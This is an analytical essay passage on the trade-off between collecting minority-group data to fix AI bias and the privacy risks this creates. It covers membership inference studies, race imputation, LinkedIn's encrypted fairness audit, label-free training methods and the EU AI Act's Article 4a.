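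*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker already has the record and learns only that it was in the training data, and that detecting membership does not in itself show a privacy risk. Knolle and colleagues accept that detecting membership may be harmless when the training data came from the general population. But they cite a model that predicts from blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against cancer, and anyone whose record trained that model has cancer. A dataset that a developer gathers only from one badly served group has the same weakness. If it consists of scans from transgender patients, learning that someone's scan is in it reveals that they are transgender.

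Knolle and colleagues tested the attack on seven clinical datasets, training 200 models on random halves of each. On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, no patients had a score of at least 0.95 with the smallest model, but one in ten did with a much larger model that was also better at diagnosis.

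Among the most exposed 1% of records in data from an emergency department, records from Black patients were 31% more common than in the dataset as a whole, and records from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common. A Black patient's record had about a 1.3% chance of being in that group, and a Medicaid patient's record about 2.3%. The difference was much larger for unusual medical findings. In a set of mammograms, images with a suspicious finding were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed as in the whole set. Across all the comparisons, smaller groups tended to be more exposed, but the correlation was only weak to moderate.

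Collecting more records from the group should reduce each member's exposure. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) derives a rough rule that if the model learns about a group mostly from that group's own records, the effect of any one record on the model's output shrinks in proportion to 1/*n<sub>g</sub>*, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of records from the group. In the population of 10 million, moving from a random sample to a balanced one raises *n<sub>g</sub>* from 2,000 to 50,000. The dataset then includes 25 times as many members, but each record has only about 1/25 of the effect. The rule rests on strong simplifications, and a few unusual people may stay exposed however large the sample is. Still, it counts against the simplest version of premise 4, in which every added record makes things worse for everyone in the group.

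### Do fairness methods increase the risk?

A developer with few records from a group may try to make better use of them by adding a fairness constraint, which forces the model during training to have nearly equal error rates across groups. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether such a constraint makes membership inference easier.

The first experiment used 2,500 artificial records. About 50 belonged to the worst-served subgroup, which was part of a minority, and half of those were used for training. The constraint raised accuracy on this subgroup's training records from 48% to 81%, but on its new records only from 42% to 54%. The attack's accuracy rose from 61% to 68%. The constraint helped the subgroup, but much of the apparent improvement came from the model memorising the subgroup's training records.

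Chang and Shokri then repeated the test on real data, including records of law students with favourable or unfavourable outcomes. Random guessing would give the attack an accuracy of 50%.

| Students | Share of data | Attack accuracy, before → after constraint | Model's accuracy on new students, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white, unfavourable | 2.3% | 72.6% → 74.5% | 28.6% → 23.3% |
| White, unfavourable | 2.7% | 71.1% → 81.8% | 10.8% → 11.8% |
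| Non-white, favourable | 13.5% | 54.1% → 55.5% | 92.2% → 94.0% |
| White, favourable | 81.5% | 51.0% → 51.5% | 98.6% → 98.1% |

They conclude that fairness reduces privacy most for the "unprivileged" subgroup, by which they mean the subgroup on which the model was least accurate. In the law school data, judging by the sizes of the groups, that was white students with the unfavourable outcome. Their risk rose by almost 11 points, while the model became only 1 point more accurate on new students like them. The risk to non-white students with the same outcome rose by 2 points. The gap between these two subgroups narrowed mainly because the model got worse for the non-white students. So the experiment shows that a fairness constraint can expose people whose outcomes are hard to predict, who may or may not belong to a minority.

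The attack also somewhat overstated the exposure of small subgroups. Chang and Shokri chose the confidence threshold that best separated members from non-members, and with 25 people on each side, some of that separation is luck. This can hardly explain the increase, though, because they chose the threshold the same way before and after adding the constraint.

Suleymanov and colleagues ran a much broader test, with five fairness methods, three attacks, several kinds of model, and ten versions of six real datasets as well as the artificial one. The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, but the fairness methods did not always raise the risk. Giving more weight to scarce groups in training lowered it slightly for simple models. Adjusting a model's outputs after training reduced the attack's success to about chance, but it also unpredictably cut accuracy for some subgroups. Chang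 and Shokri had seen a similar loss on their artificial data, where this kind of adjustment equalised errors mostly by making the model worse for a subgroup it had served well.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suleymanov and colleagues included the kind of constraint that Chang and Shokri had used, and it did badly on privacy with decision trees, the models Chang and Shokri tested on real data. With random forests, which combine many trees, the same constraint reduced the risk more than any other method that changed the training. The broader test refutes the claim that fairness always reduces privacy. The results also depend on the attack. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites research in which fairness methods protected people against standard attacks but made them more vulnerable to attacks that took their group into account.

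Medical image models often pick up a patient's sex, age or race from an X-ray. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that how strongly a model encoded these traits was almost unrelated to the patient's exposure, meaning how easily the patient could be singled out. They left three large image networks unchanged and trained small classifiers on the networks' latent representations. Each set-up had 200 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the patients. On the main dataset, all 72 correlations between encoding and exposure were small enough to count as zero.

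The size of the classifier and the length of its training mattered much more. With a network built for radiology, the simplest classifier had an attack score of 0.694. A larger one, trained for 30 passes through the data, scored 0.907, although the two were about equally good at diagnosis (0.772 and 0.766 on the same scale). When Askari and Golnari stopped training the larger classifier after five passes, its attack score fell to 0.694 and its diagnostic score was 0.770.

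These results show that a developer can cause or avoid much of this exposure without changing whose records are in the dataset. They don't show that small groups are safe, because the analysis adjusted for group size. Nor do they contradict Chang and Shokri, since Askari and Golnari never added a fairness constraint. Askari and Golnari also erased much of the demographic information from the representations, which took no new records. The rate at which one network called sick people healthy had differed by 16.7 points between patients under 40 and the reference age group, and the erasure cut that difference to 5.4 points. It hardly changed the risk of membership inference.

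Limiting who can query the model also helps. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* (2026), Knolle recommends either this or differential privacy, which has its own uneven drawbacks.

A larger sample may help less against attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants to fill in a missing entry. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) describe a version in which the attacker submits the record with each possible value of the entry, such as "married" and "single", and sees which value makes the model most confident in the person's true outcome. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between marital status and income among women in census data and weakened it among men, the attack worked better on women and worse on men. The attack exploits a pattern found across the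 whole group, so adding more members with the same pattern would presumably not weaken it.

### A harm that needs no attacker

Being in the training data can also affect a patient's own care. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, split patients' heart recordings, X-rays and health records into earlier and later ones. They trained models on the earlier records of random halves of the patients, then tested them on every patient's later records. In every dataset, training on a patient's earlier records significantly changed the predictions for a substantial share of later ones, shifting them towards the patient's previous state of health. Most of the changes were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. In the emergency records, the share of later records affected ranged from 0.04% to 2.25%, depending on the type of model. Models that had trained on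 a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition when the patient came back with one, but were more accurate when the patient's health had not changed.

The study found a modest number of missed diagnoses in a simulation without doctors, and it did not compare groups. But sampling rates matter here, because developers often use medical models on the population that supplied the data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the women it screens. If a hospital system trained a model on the balanced dataset described above and used it on its patients, a quarter of the group's members would be assessed by a model trained on their own records, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Even if each contributor faced the same small risk, the share of people exposed to it would be 49 times as large in the group as outside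 it. A developer would have to weigh that against the diagnoses that the model gets right only because the group is in the data.

### Leaks, reuse and false alerts

Other harms come from the stored records rather than the model. Cresswell notes that collecting and keeping people's group labels for fairness work exposes them to ordinary leaks and hacks, but does not estimate how often these happen. However often they happen, a thief who copies the balanced dataset gets records of one in four members of the group but only one in 200 other people.

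The same applies to reuse, as when Microsoft and Amazon downloaded IBM's Flickr faces. In medicine, training a model is usually already a second use of the records. In their later paper, Knolle and colleagues note that this training mostly happens under broad consent or a waiver, and that patients rarely hear about it. A file covering a quarter of a small group would be very useful to anyone trying to find its members if the records carried names, and much less useful if they didn't, which is a strong reason to remove the names.

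Collecting more data about people can also produce more false alerts when an organisation uses the data to flag them. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks each person against many indicators, such as having been near a crime scene, and flags anyone who matches at least a set number. Innocent people match some indicators by chance. With *k* indicators, each with a probability *p* of a chance match, the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with mean *kp*.

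Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, under a system that checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. In the lightly watched neighbourhood, people have a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, so they average half a match, and the system flags about 1,400 of them. In the heavily watched one, the chance is 2%, people average two matches, and the system flags about 32,300. Four times the exposure produces more than twenty times the false alerts because three matches is far above the average in the first neighbourhood but close to it in the second.

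In the model, if the heavily watched neighbourhood had a threshold of six matches, the system would flag about 1,660 people there, close to the 1,400 in the other neighbourhood. Pollanen's claim that adjusting thresholds cannot remove this disparity is therefore too strong. Pollanen concedes elsewhere that separate thresholds might equalise the rates, but objects that they would only write the unequal exposure into the rules. They would also make real offenders in the heavily watched neighbourhood harder to catch.

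The size of the effect depends on the assumptions, including that matches are independent and that one fixed threshold applies to everyone. Pollanen had no data from working surveillance systems to check them against. The direction of the effect seems to hold wherever more data about a person means more chances of an accidental match.

If an app logs more of a minority's activity because it serves them badly, and also searches those logs for suspicious behaviour, members of that minority have more chances to be flagged. Its developer could prevent this by keeping the logs used to check for errors out of the system that flags people. Collecting a training set of unnamed faces doesn't create this problem, because it produces no alerts about the people in it.

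## Can a gap be found and fixed without recording who belongs to the group?

A developer may already have plenty of records from a badly served group without knowing which records they are. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that nobody can close the gap without recording who belongs to the group.

Some information about membership is unavoidable. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on 6% of recordings, and one user in ten has a particular accent. It may fail 6% of the time for everyone, or on 33% of recordings from people with the accent and 3% of everyone else's. If developers know only the overall figure, the error rate for people with the accent could be anything from 0% to 60%. But they could link errors to accents using the probability that each speaker has the accent, encrypted answers that nobody can read, or a sample of volunteers, without permanently labelling every user.

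### What can go wrong with a list of members

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the risks of collecting labels, the most obvious of which is exposure. An employer or advertiser can use a label to discriminate, and state agencies increasingly ask companies for their data, which can lead to undocumented people being detained or deported.

How often a company misclassifies people depends partly on how it gets its labels. Asking people produces the most accurate labels, but many decline to answer. Paid staff can label everyone's photograph, but they can't tell a person's sexual orientation from a face. Statistical guessing is cheap and common, but it carries the greatest risk of error. A correct label may also be unsuitable for an audit. If strangers see a woman as a different race from the one she reports on forms, an audit based on those forms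 may miss the discrimination she faces.

Organisations also reuse labels in unexpected ways. The US government trained a tool called PATTERN on prisoners' demographic and criminal records to assess their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use PATTERN to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

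The broadest risk is that fairness becomes a reason to build more surveillance infrastructure around groups that have already endured much intrusive data collection. People may respond by withholding information about themselves, as when far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status after learning that the dating app had shared it with analytics firms. Andrus and Villeneuve add that whoever holds the labels also gets to decide what counts as unfair.

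They describe individual cases, so their account can't establish how often these harms occur. They also acknowledge the drawbacks of having no labels. Early in the pandemic, most local and state records of Covid-19 patients in the US often left out race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

### Guessing from a name and an address

Imputation means estimating a missing label from other information. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with census figures on places. Let $a_k$ be the share of people with a given surname who belong to race *k*, and $b_k$ the share of all people of race *k* who live in a given area. For someone with that surname in that area, the probability of belonging to race 1 is

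$$\frac{a_1 b_1}{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + a_3 b_3 + \cdots}$$

If 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain area, the probability that someone with that surname who lives there is Black is 0.3 × 4 / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%.

The person is never asked their race and usually never learns that someone guessed it, but the analyst ends up with a racial probability beside every name. American regulators used such estimates in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, because lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race outside mortgages.

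Wrong guesses about membership distort the measured gap. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to a group. It fails on 20% of the members and 5% of the others, so the true gap is 15 points. The imputation misses 30 members and counts 30 non-members as members, so 94% of its labels are still correct.

| Who gets the wrong label | Error rate, labelled members | Error rate, labelled non-members | Measured gap |
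|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members and typical non-members | 15.5% | 5.5% | 10 points |
| Members with a 5% error rate and non-members with a 20% error rate | 24.5% | 4.5% | 20 points |

In the first row, mixing the two groups makes them look more alike. In the second, the model serves the members missed by the method well and the outsiders it picks up badly, perhaps because those outsiders live in the same poor district. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) analyses both effects. Mixing pulls estimates for minorities towards the majority's, even when most labels are right. In the paper's North Carolina data on car insurance prices, the labelling errors also varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, so a measured gap could be too small or too large. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which imputation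 errors biased the measured gap in loan approvals by up to 43%.

Imputing race from names can be less accurate for women than for men. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) compared imputed race with self-reported race for more than 38 million voters in six southern states. A version of the method that also uses first names was right for 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference arises because many women take their husband's surname. Old voter files in North Carolina show women's earlier surnames. Using those names raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race.

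That repair needs an extra fact about each woman. Dasanaike's alternative is to leave out a surname that a woman shares with her partner, but the analyst then has to work out whom she lives with. So making the guesses less biased means looking more closely at people's households. Dasanaike also calculates that the bias is largest where a group is small, which is where a developer is most likely to have too few labels.

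Using probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group helps, but *ℓBISG* (2026) states that this requires names to be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. A speech recogniser could easily violate this condition. Two Asian women on the same street, one called Nguyen and the other Smith by marriage, may well differ in how much English they speak at home, which could affect how accurately the recogniser transcribes them.

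*ℓBISG* also describes a method that uses lists of names typical of each group and does about as well as the census method. Its tests include guessing people's religious sect in Lebanon. Auditors could use this method in countries without suitable census tables, but so could anyone else with such lists.

### Is it wrong to guess?

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, think that critics of gender prediction have conflated the legitimacy of a prediction with the validity of a measurement built on predictions. They define a prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Every prediction does so to some degree, because even a correct guess treats gender as something an outsider can read off a face or a name. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed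 to capture. They reserve "imputation" for predictions that serve only to audit or describe a system and lead only to conclusions about the aggregate or to structural changes.

Their example is recruiters who look candidates up online and see their photographs. Recruiters react to the gender they perceive, so estimating perceived gender from the same photographs can be a valid way to measure their discrimination, and may be more suitable than using the candidates' self-reported gender. Self-reported gender may be more suitable for measuring differences in wages.

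The distinction is sound, but it concerns only what people do with the guesses. The calculation is the same either way, because an aggregate is a sum over individuals and the auditor has to guess each person's group first. Dong and Wang concede that the boundary is fuzzy and that companies can use BISG, which researchers developed to study health disparities, to target advertisements at individuals. Calling a file of guesses "imputation" therefore doesn't protect anyone unless something prevents its reuse. Adding up the guesses doesn't make them valid either, because errors like those Dasanaike found don't cancel out.

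Dong and Wang also accept that imputation is unsuitable for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, because it is likely to misclassify them. If a face-matching program fails on trans women, guessing everyone's gender from their faces will not reveal the failure, so someone has to ask people how they identify.

Their verdict is milder than the title suggests, because they accept that an illegitimate prediction may still be permissible if it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative could and restricts people as little as possible. Illegitimacy therefore counts against a prediction without ruling it out, and a design that destroys the individual guesses reduces that illegitimacy.

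### LinkedIn's encrypted audit

LinkedIn has built such a design. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that only about 6% of its American members had stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The engineers tried to correct statistically for who had chosen to answer, but the corrected estimates were reliable only in direction, not in size. The company now combines the survey answers with BISG estimates.

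Two teams take part. A testing team handles the racial data, and a product team knows how the product treated each member. A measurement goes like this:

1. The testing team changes about 5% of the survey answers at random, so that nobody can be sure of any one answer. This is a form of differential privacy, which uses noise to limit how much a result can reveal about one person. The team adds the BISG estimates and blurs those that are nearly certain, so that they can't be told apart from survey answers.
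2. It encrypts the member numbers and the racial probabilities, sends them to the product team, and deletes its readable copy.
3. The product team encrypts the member numbers again with its own key, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends a table of its own, with encrypted member numbers and encrypted test results.
4. The testing team adds its key to the member numbers in that second table. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so each member now has the same scrambled number in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the numbers.
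5. It decrypts the racial probabilities, which no longer have a member attached, and uses them to add up the test results, which remain encrypted.
6. The product team decrypts the totals.

If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that member *i* belongs to group *j*, and $v_i$ is that member's test result, the average for the group is

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}$$

A member with a 60% chance of being Hispanic counts as 0.6 of a person in the Hispanic average.

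Neither team holds a member's identity, race and test result together in readable form. The testing team briefly holds racial probabilities beside member numbers before encrypting them. Both teams also work for LinkedIn, which keeps its members' names and locations and could estimate their race again at any time. The encryption protects members against a curious employee or a thief, but not if the company changes its policy.

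Osoba and colleagues tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant gap in either. For the system that ranked members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else. For the system that recommended items to members, they compared six racial groups.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Many people's race is hard to estimate from their names and addresses, and Osoba and colleagues warn that uncertain estimates shrink measured gaps towards zero. In the extreme case, if every member had the same racial probabilities, all the groups would have identical averages however badly the product treated one of them. The margins of error also leave out uncertainty in the racial estimates. The test reports a gap only when the groups' margins don't overlap, so it can miss a difference that a direct comparison would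 detect.

### Splitting an answer in two

LinkedIn's system is a form of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for hiring that uses people's own answers instead of guesses.

After applying for a job, a candidate gives an answer *x* to an independent third party. The third party picks a random number *r*, keeps *x* + *r* and gives the hiring company *x* − *r*. Neither number reveals the answer by itself, but half their sum is *x*.

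Suppose three candidates answer 1 (member), 0 (not a member) and 1, and their random numbers are 5, 9 and 2. The third party holds each answer plus its random number, which gives 6, 9 and 3, a total of 18. The company holds each answer minus its random number, which gives −4, −9 and −1, a total of −14. The two totals add up to 4, and half of that is 2, so both parties learn that there are two members without combining any one person's numbers. Counting how many members were hired without showing the third party who was hired takes further cryptographic steps.

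In this version the third party receives the answer and chooses the random number, so the candidate has to trust it to delete both. Splitting the answer on the candidate's phone would remove the need for that trust.

Secure computation adds no noise, so it suits small samples better than differential privacy does. He and colleagues cite a test in which fairness measurements stayed reliable with 1,000 people under a moderate amount of noise, but needed more than 5,000 under a much stricter privacy setting. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses secure computation to measure wage gaps by gender and race across employers.

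Exact totals can still reveal information about individuals. If a company had one Roma applicant and the audit reports that it hired 0% of Roma applicants, readers learn that this person was rejected. LinkedIn sets minimum group sizes partly for this reason, but a minimum also excludes the smallest groups from the audit. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that encryption doesn't fix badly chosen categories or give people a say in how a company uses the results. For example, a form that offers only "man" and "woman" misdescribes a nonbinary applicant whether or not the answer is encrypted.

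### Would people answer?

He and colleagues put the idea to 833 job seekers in Europe, including 300 recruited specifically from people who were not white, and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants first had to show they understood a short illustrated explanation, then rated features of the audit. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable). A score of 80 is an average rating and does not mean 80% of people would take part.

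| Feature of the audit | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| No payment / $1 / $5 | 40 / 59 / 80 |
| Encryption alone / encryption with the data split between parties | 76 / 86 |
| Storage by a specialist company / by a research centre | 57 / 77 |
| Audit by the maker of the hiring software / by auditors or regulators | 64 / 74 |
| Demographic data only / hiring decisions and qualifications as well | 67 / 75 |

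Participants preferred to hand over more data, and He et al. suspect this was because the larger request seemed more likely to do some good. Payment had the most influence on participants' choices between complete designs, but they ranked it last when asked what mattered to them.

Non-white participants were more accepting of weak protection than white participants. They gave encryption alone a score of 80 and storage by a company 61, while white participants gave them 74 and 54. According to He and colleagues, this means that disadvantaged groups tend to put fairness ahead of privacy. It might also mean that the people with the most to gain from an audit will accept worse terms, in which case a company could obtain their labels without protecting them well.

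The choices were hypothetical, and the participants came from a website that pays people to take surveys. Only eight were nonbinary. People may find a well-designed audit acceptable and still not fill in the form, so LinkedIn's 6% is a useful corrective, though it comes from a different country and a different kind of request.

### Training without labels

Other methods try to help a badly served group without identifying its members. In the simplest, Just Train Twice, the developer trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Since networks tend to learn simple patterns first, the first model's errors should mostly be examples that don't fit those patterns.

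Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well a model's errors identify a minority. In a standard test, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. 95% of the birds appear against the expected background, and the other 5% are the minority. If the network's answer matches the background 98% of the time, about 72% of its errors will come from the minority. That share depends heavily on how often the answer matches the background. By the same formula, if it matched only 80% of the time, 17% of the errors would come from the minority.

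Full group labels still improve results. Garg and colleagues report that the lowest accuracy for any group of birds was 86.7% with Just Train Twice and 90.7% with a method that used full group labels. In a set of celebrity photographs, the figures were 81.1% and 89.3%. Just Train Twice still needs group labels for a smaller set of examples, which the developer uses to choose its settings.

Garg and colleagues' own method doesn't need those either. It sends each training example to an "easy" branch if the model got it right and a "hard" branch if it didn't, trains a separate final part of the network for each branch, and repeats the process until further branches stop helping. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds pictured on water and 73% of the blond men in the celebrity photographs.

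The finished model keeps its branches and outputs which one each new picture falls into. Garg and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets a developer see the groups the model has found. But if a hard branch consists mostly of one minority, the output is in effect a guess at whether each user belongs to that minority. A developer who wanted to avoid labels would have to discard it.

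Methods that don't record group membership can't confirm that they have helped any particular group. *Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) presents a method that searches unlabelled data for sparse regions where a model does badly. In Chicago crime records, it picked out the city's north side. A person then has to judge whether such a region corresponds to a real social group, and in one case the group the method found was mostly white. Identifying whom the model is failing still takes some knowledge of group membership.

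### Which technique serves which task

| Technique | Detecting a gap | Correcting it | Monitoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Only for groups that names and places reveal; the size may be wrong | Poorly, because wrong labels misdirect the training | Yes, if the labelling errors stay stable |
| LinkedIn's system | As for imputation, with less exposure | Only by testing each new version | Yes |
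| Secure computation on people's own answers | Yes, if enough members answer | Mainly by testing each new version | Yes, if new users keep answering |
| Training without labels | Suggests where to look | Sometimes | No |

For labels, then, premise 3 is true only in a weak form, because detecting a gap takes some information about membership but not a list of every member. If 400 members of a group volunteer for a test and the model fails on 10% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, provided the volunteers resemble the rest of the group. Many corrections need no labels. For example, a developer can improve the lighting or train a wider network for everybody, then repeat the test.

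The difficulty is greatest for people whose membership is private and dangerous to reveal, such as gay users in a country that prosecutes them. An audit can't infer their membership from names and addresses, so it has to ask them. Splitting each answer before it leaves the user's phone would protect them better than any of the other techniques, but users would still have to trust that it worked.

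## When does the law allow sensitive data to be used against bias?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally forbids anyone to use what it calls special categories of personal data. An auditor who asks people about their disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation is collecting such data. The special categories also include religion, political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. They don't include sex or age, so the ordinary privacy rules apply when a developer checks whether a model fails women or pensioners.

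The ban's exceptions include explicit consent and uses that a law permits because of a substantial public interest. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relied on the public-interest exception to let some developers use special category data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that permission with a wider one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

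### Who may use the data

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, and a deployer as whoever uses the system in their work.

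The 2024 act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data against bias, and paragraph 1 of Article 4a keeps that permission. Paragraph 2 extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, such as employers and public offices, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The groups added by paragraph 2 may use the data only against biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

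Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases of this kind and correct them. Paragraph 2 permits everyone else to do so but expressly creates no obligation. The providers' duty has not yet begun, because the 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and its partners warn that systems already on the market by the 2027 date may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Legislators started the permission early so that providers could test for bias lawfully while they prepare.

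### Six conditions and a hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 20,000 job applications a year. Applicants record spoken answers, and software from an outside company scores the answers and shortlists half the applicants. The chain suspects that the software gives low scores to people with speech disabilities, such as a stammer, who make up about 300 of the applicants each year. Information about disability usually counts as health data, so the chain needs an exception to the ban. As a deployer of a high-risk system, it can turn to paragraph 2, because the bias it suspects would be unlawful discrimination.

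The chain could ask applicants whether they have a speech disability. Applicants could leave the question blank, since Article 4a allows organisations to use data but doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. The chain could also search old requests for extra time or other adjustments, but applicants made those requests for a different purpose, so the chain would be using their health data against bias without having asked them.

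Either way, the use must be "strictly necessary", which limits how much data the chain can collect. If the software shortlists only 30% of applicants with speech disabilities, a random sample of 100 of them would reveal the gap, because the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The chain would struggle to justify labelling all 300, or recording a diagnosis when a yes or no would be enough.

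It must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. If the software scored written CVs, the chain could submit pairs of invented CVs that differed only in mentioning a disability, and would have no need of real applicants' health data. Artificial recordings of a stammer may be a poorer substitute. An anonymous survey would not help, because nobody could match its answers to the scores.
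2. The chain must set technical limits on reuse and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Codes work well for a table of scores and yes-or-no labels but poorly for the recordings, since a voice can identify its owner.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the chain must control and document their access. A large chain can keep the labels away from hiring managers. In a small firm, the personnel officer who runs the audit may also choose the staff.
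4. No other party may receive the data or gain access to it. The chain therefore cannot send labelled recordings to the software company, which is probably the only one able to retrain the model.
5. The chain must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records must explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked. A vague statement that the company cares about inclusion would not be enough.

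The first condition allows sensitive data only where other data would fail, which comes close to writing premise 3 of the dilemma into law. But it only addresses the choice between kinds of data, and the best repair may need no data at all. If the software cuts off every answer after 30 seconds, people who stammer may run out of time, and the chain can remove the limit. Strict necessity presumably requires the chain to consider that repair before using sensitive data. Inferring disability from the recordings would not avoid the rules, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait is also special category data.

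The ban on sharing causes the most trouble in this case. The chain can tell the software company that the shortlisting rates were 50% and 30%, because those totals identify nobody. But to retrain the model, the company may have to find its own recordings of people with speech disabilities. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the outside storage and outside auditors preferred by the job seekers He and colleagues surveyed. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether a contractor working on the chain's instructions would be one, or whether sending half of a split answer would count as transmitting the data. A design like LinkedIn's, which keeps everything inside one company, fits the wording more easily.

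Deletion makes ongoing monitoring harder, because the chain would probably need labels from a new set of applicants to check next year's version of the software. It would store fewer records at any one time, but over the years more people would have to disclose a disability. Deleting the recordings used to retrain a model also doesn't remove anything the model has memorised from them.

### How strict necessity came back

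The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a drive to reduce the burden of EU rules on business, would have loosened the wording by dropping "strictly". Providers of high-risk systems could have used sensitive data where "necessary", and everybody else where "necessary and proportionate". The Commission argued that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. It carried out no impact assessment, saying that its amendments were technical.

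Two EU data protection bodies replied in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle but wanted the strict necessity standard to apply to everyone. For systems outside the high-risk list, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias did enough harm to justify using such data. They complained that the Commission had given no examples of such cases.

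The Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored the strict necessity test in its negotiating position of 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament's position did the same, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final text applies the stricter test to both paragraphs. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and may exclude some groups from a public service.

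The authorities did not get everything they asked for. Article 4a lists the kinds of harm that a bias must be likely to cause, but it does not require the harm to be serious, and a negative effect on a fundamental right can be small. Restoring the word "strictly" may also matter less than you would expect from the argument over it, because the Commission's draft already contained essentially the same six conditions. Under either version, the supermarket chain would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. "Strictly" probably makes the most difference to how many people the chain labels and how much it records about each.

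### The objections

Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, accepted that organisations need sensitive data and generally endorsed the extension in a joint statement of March 2026. The Dutch human rights institute sent the statement to the Dutch Senate as a follow-up to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks distinguished between collecting sensitive data while developing a system and collecting it to audit the system after it has been built. They said both can be legitimate, but each needs its own justification, and the risk of discrimination does not automatically justify both. They feared that without a link to concrete duties against discrimination, collecting sensitive data would become normal whether or not it reduced bias, and could lead to wider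 profiling and surveillance.

They were commenting on the Commission's draft, and the legislators later granted their main request, a requirement of strict necessity. The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, criticised the final deal in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*. EDF agrees that organisations must find and correct bias against disabled people, but objects that they may now use disabled people's data to do so without consent, and will often decide for themselves when they need the data and how much to take. It also reports that more than 80 children's rights groups, other organisations and experts had asked the legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a. The final article does not exclude it.

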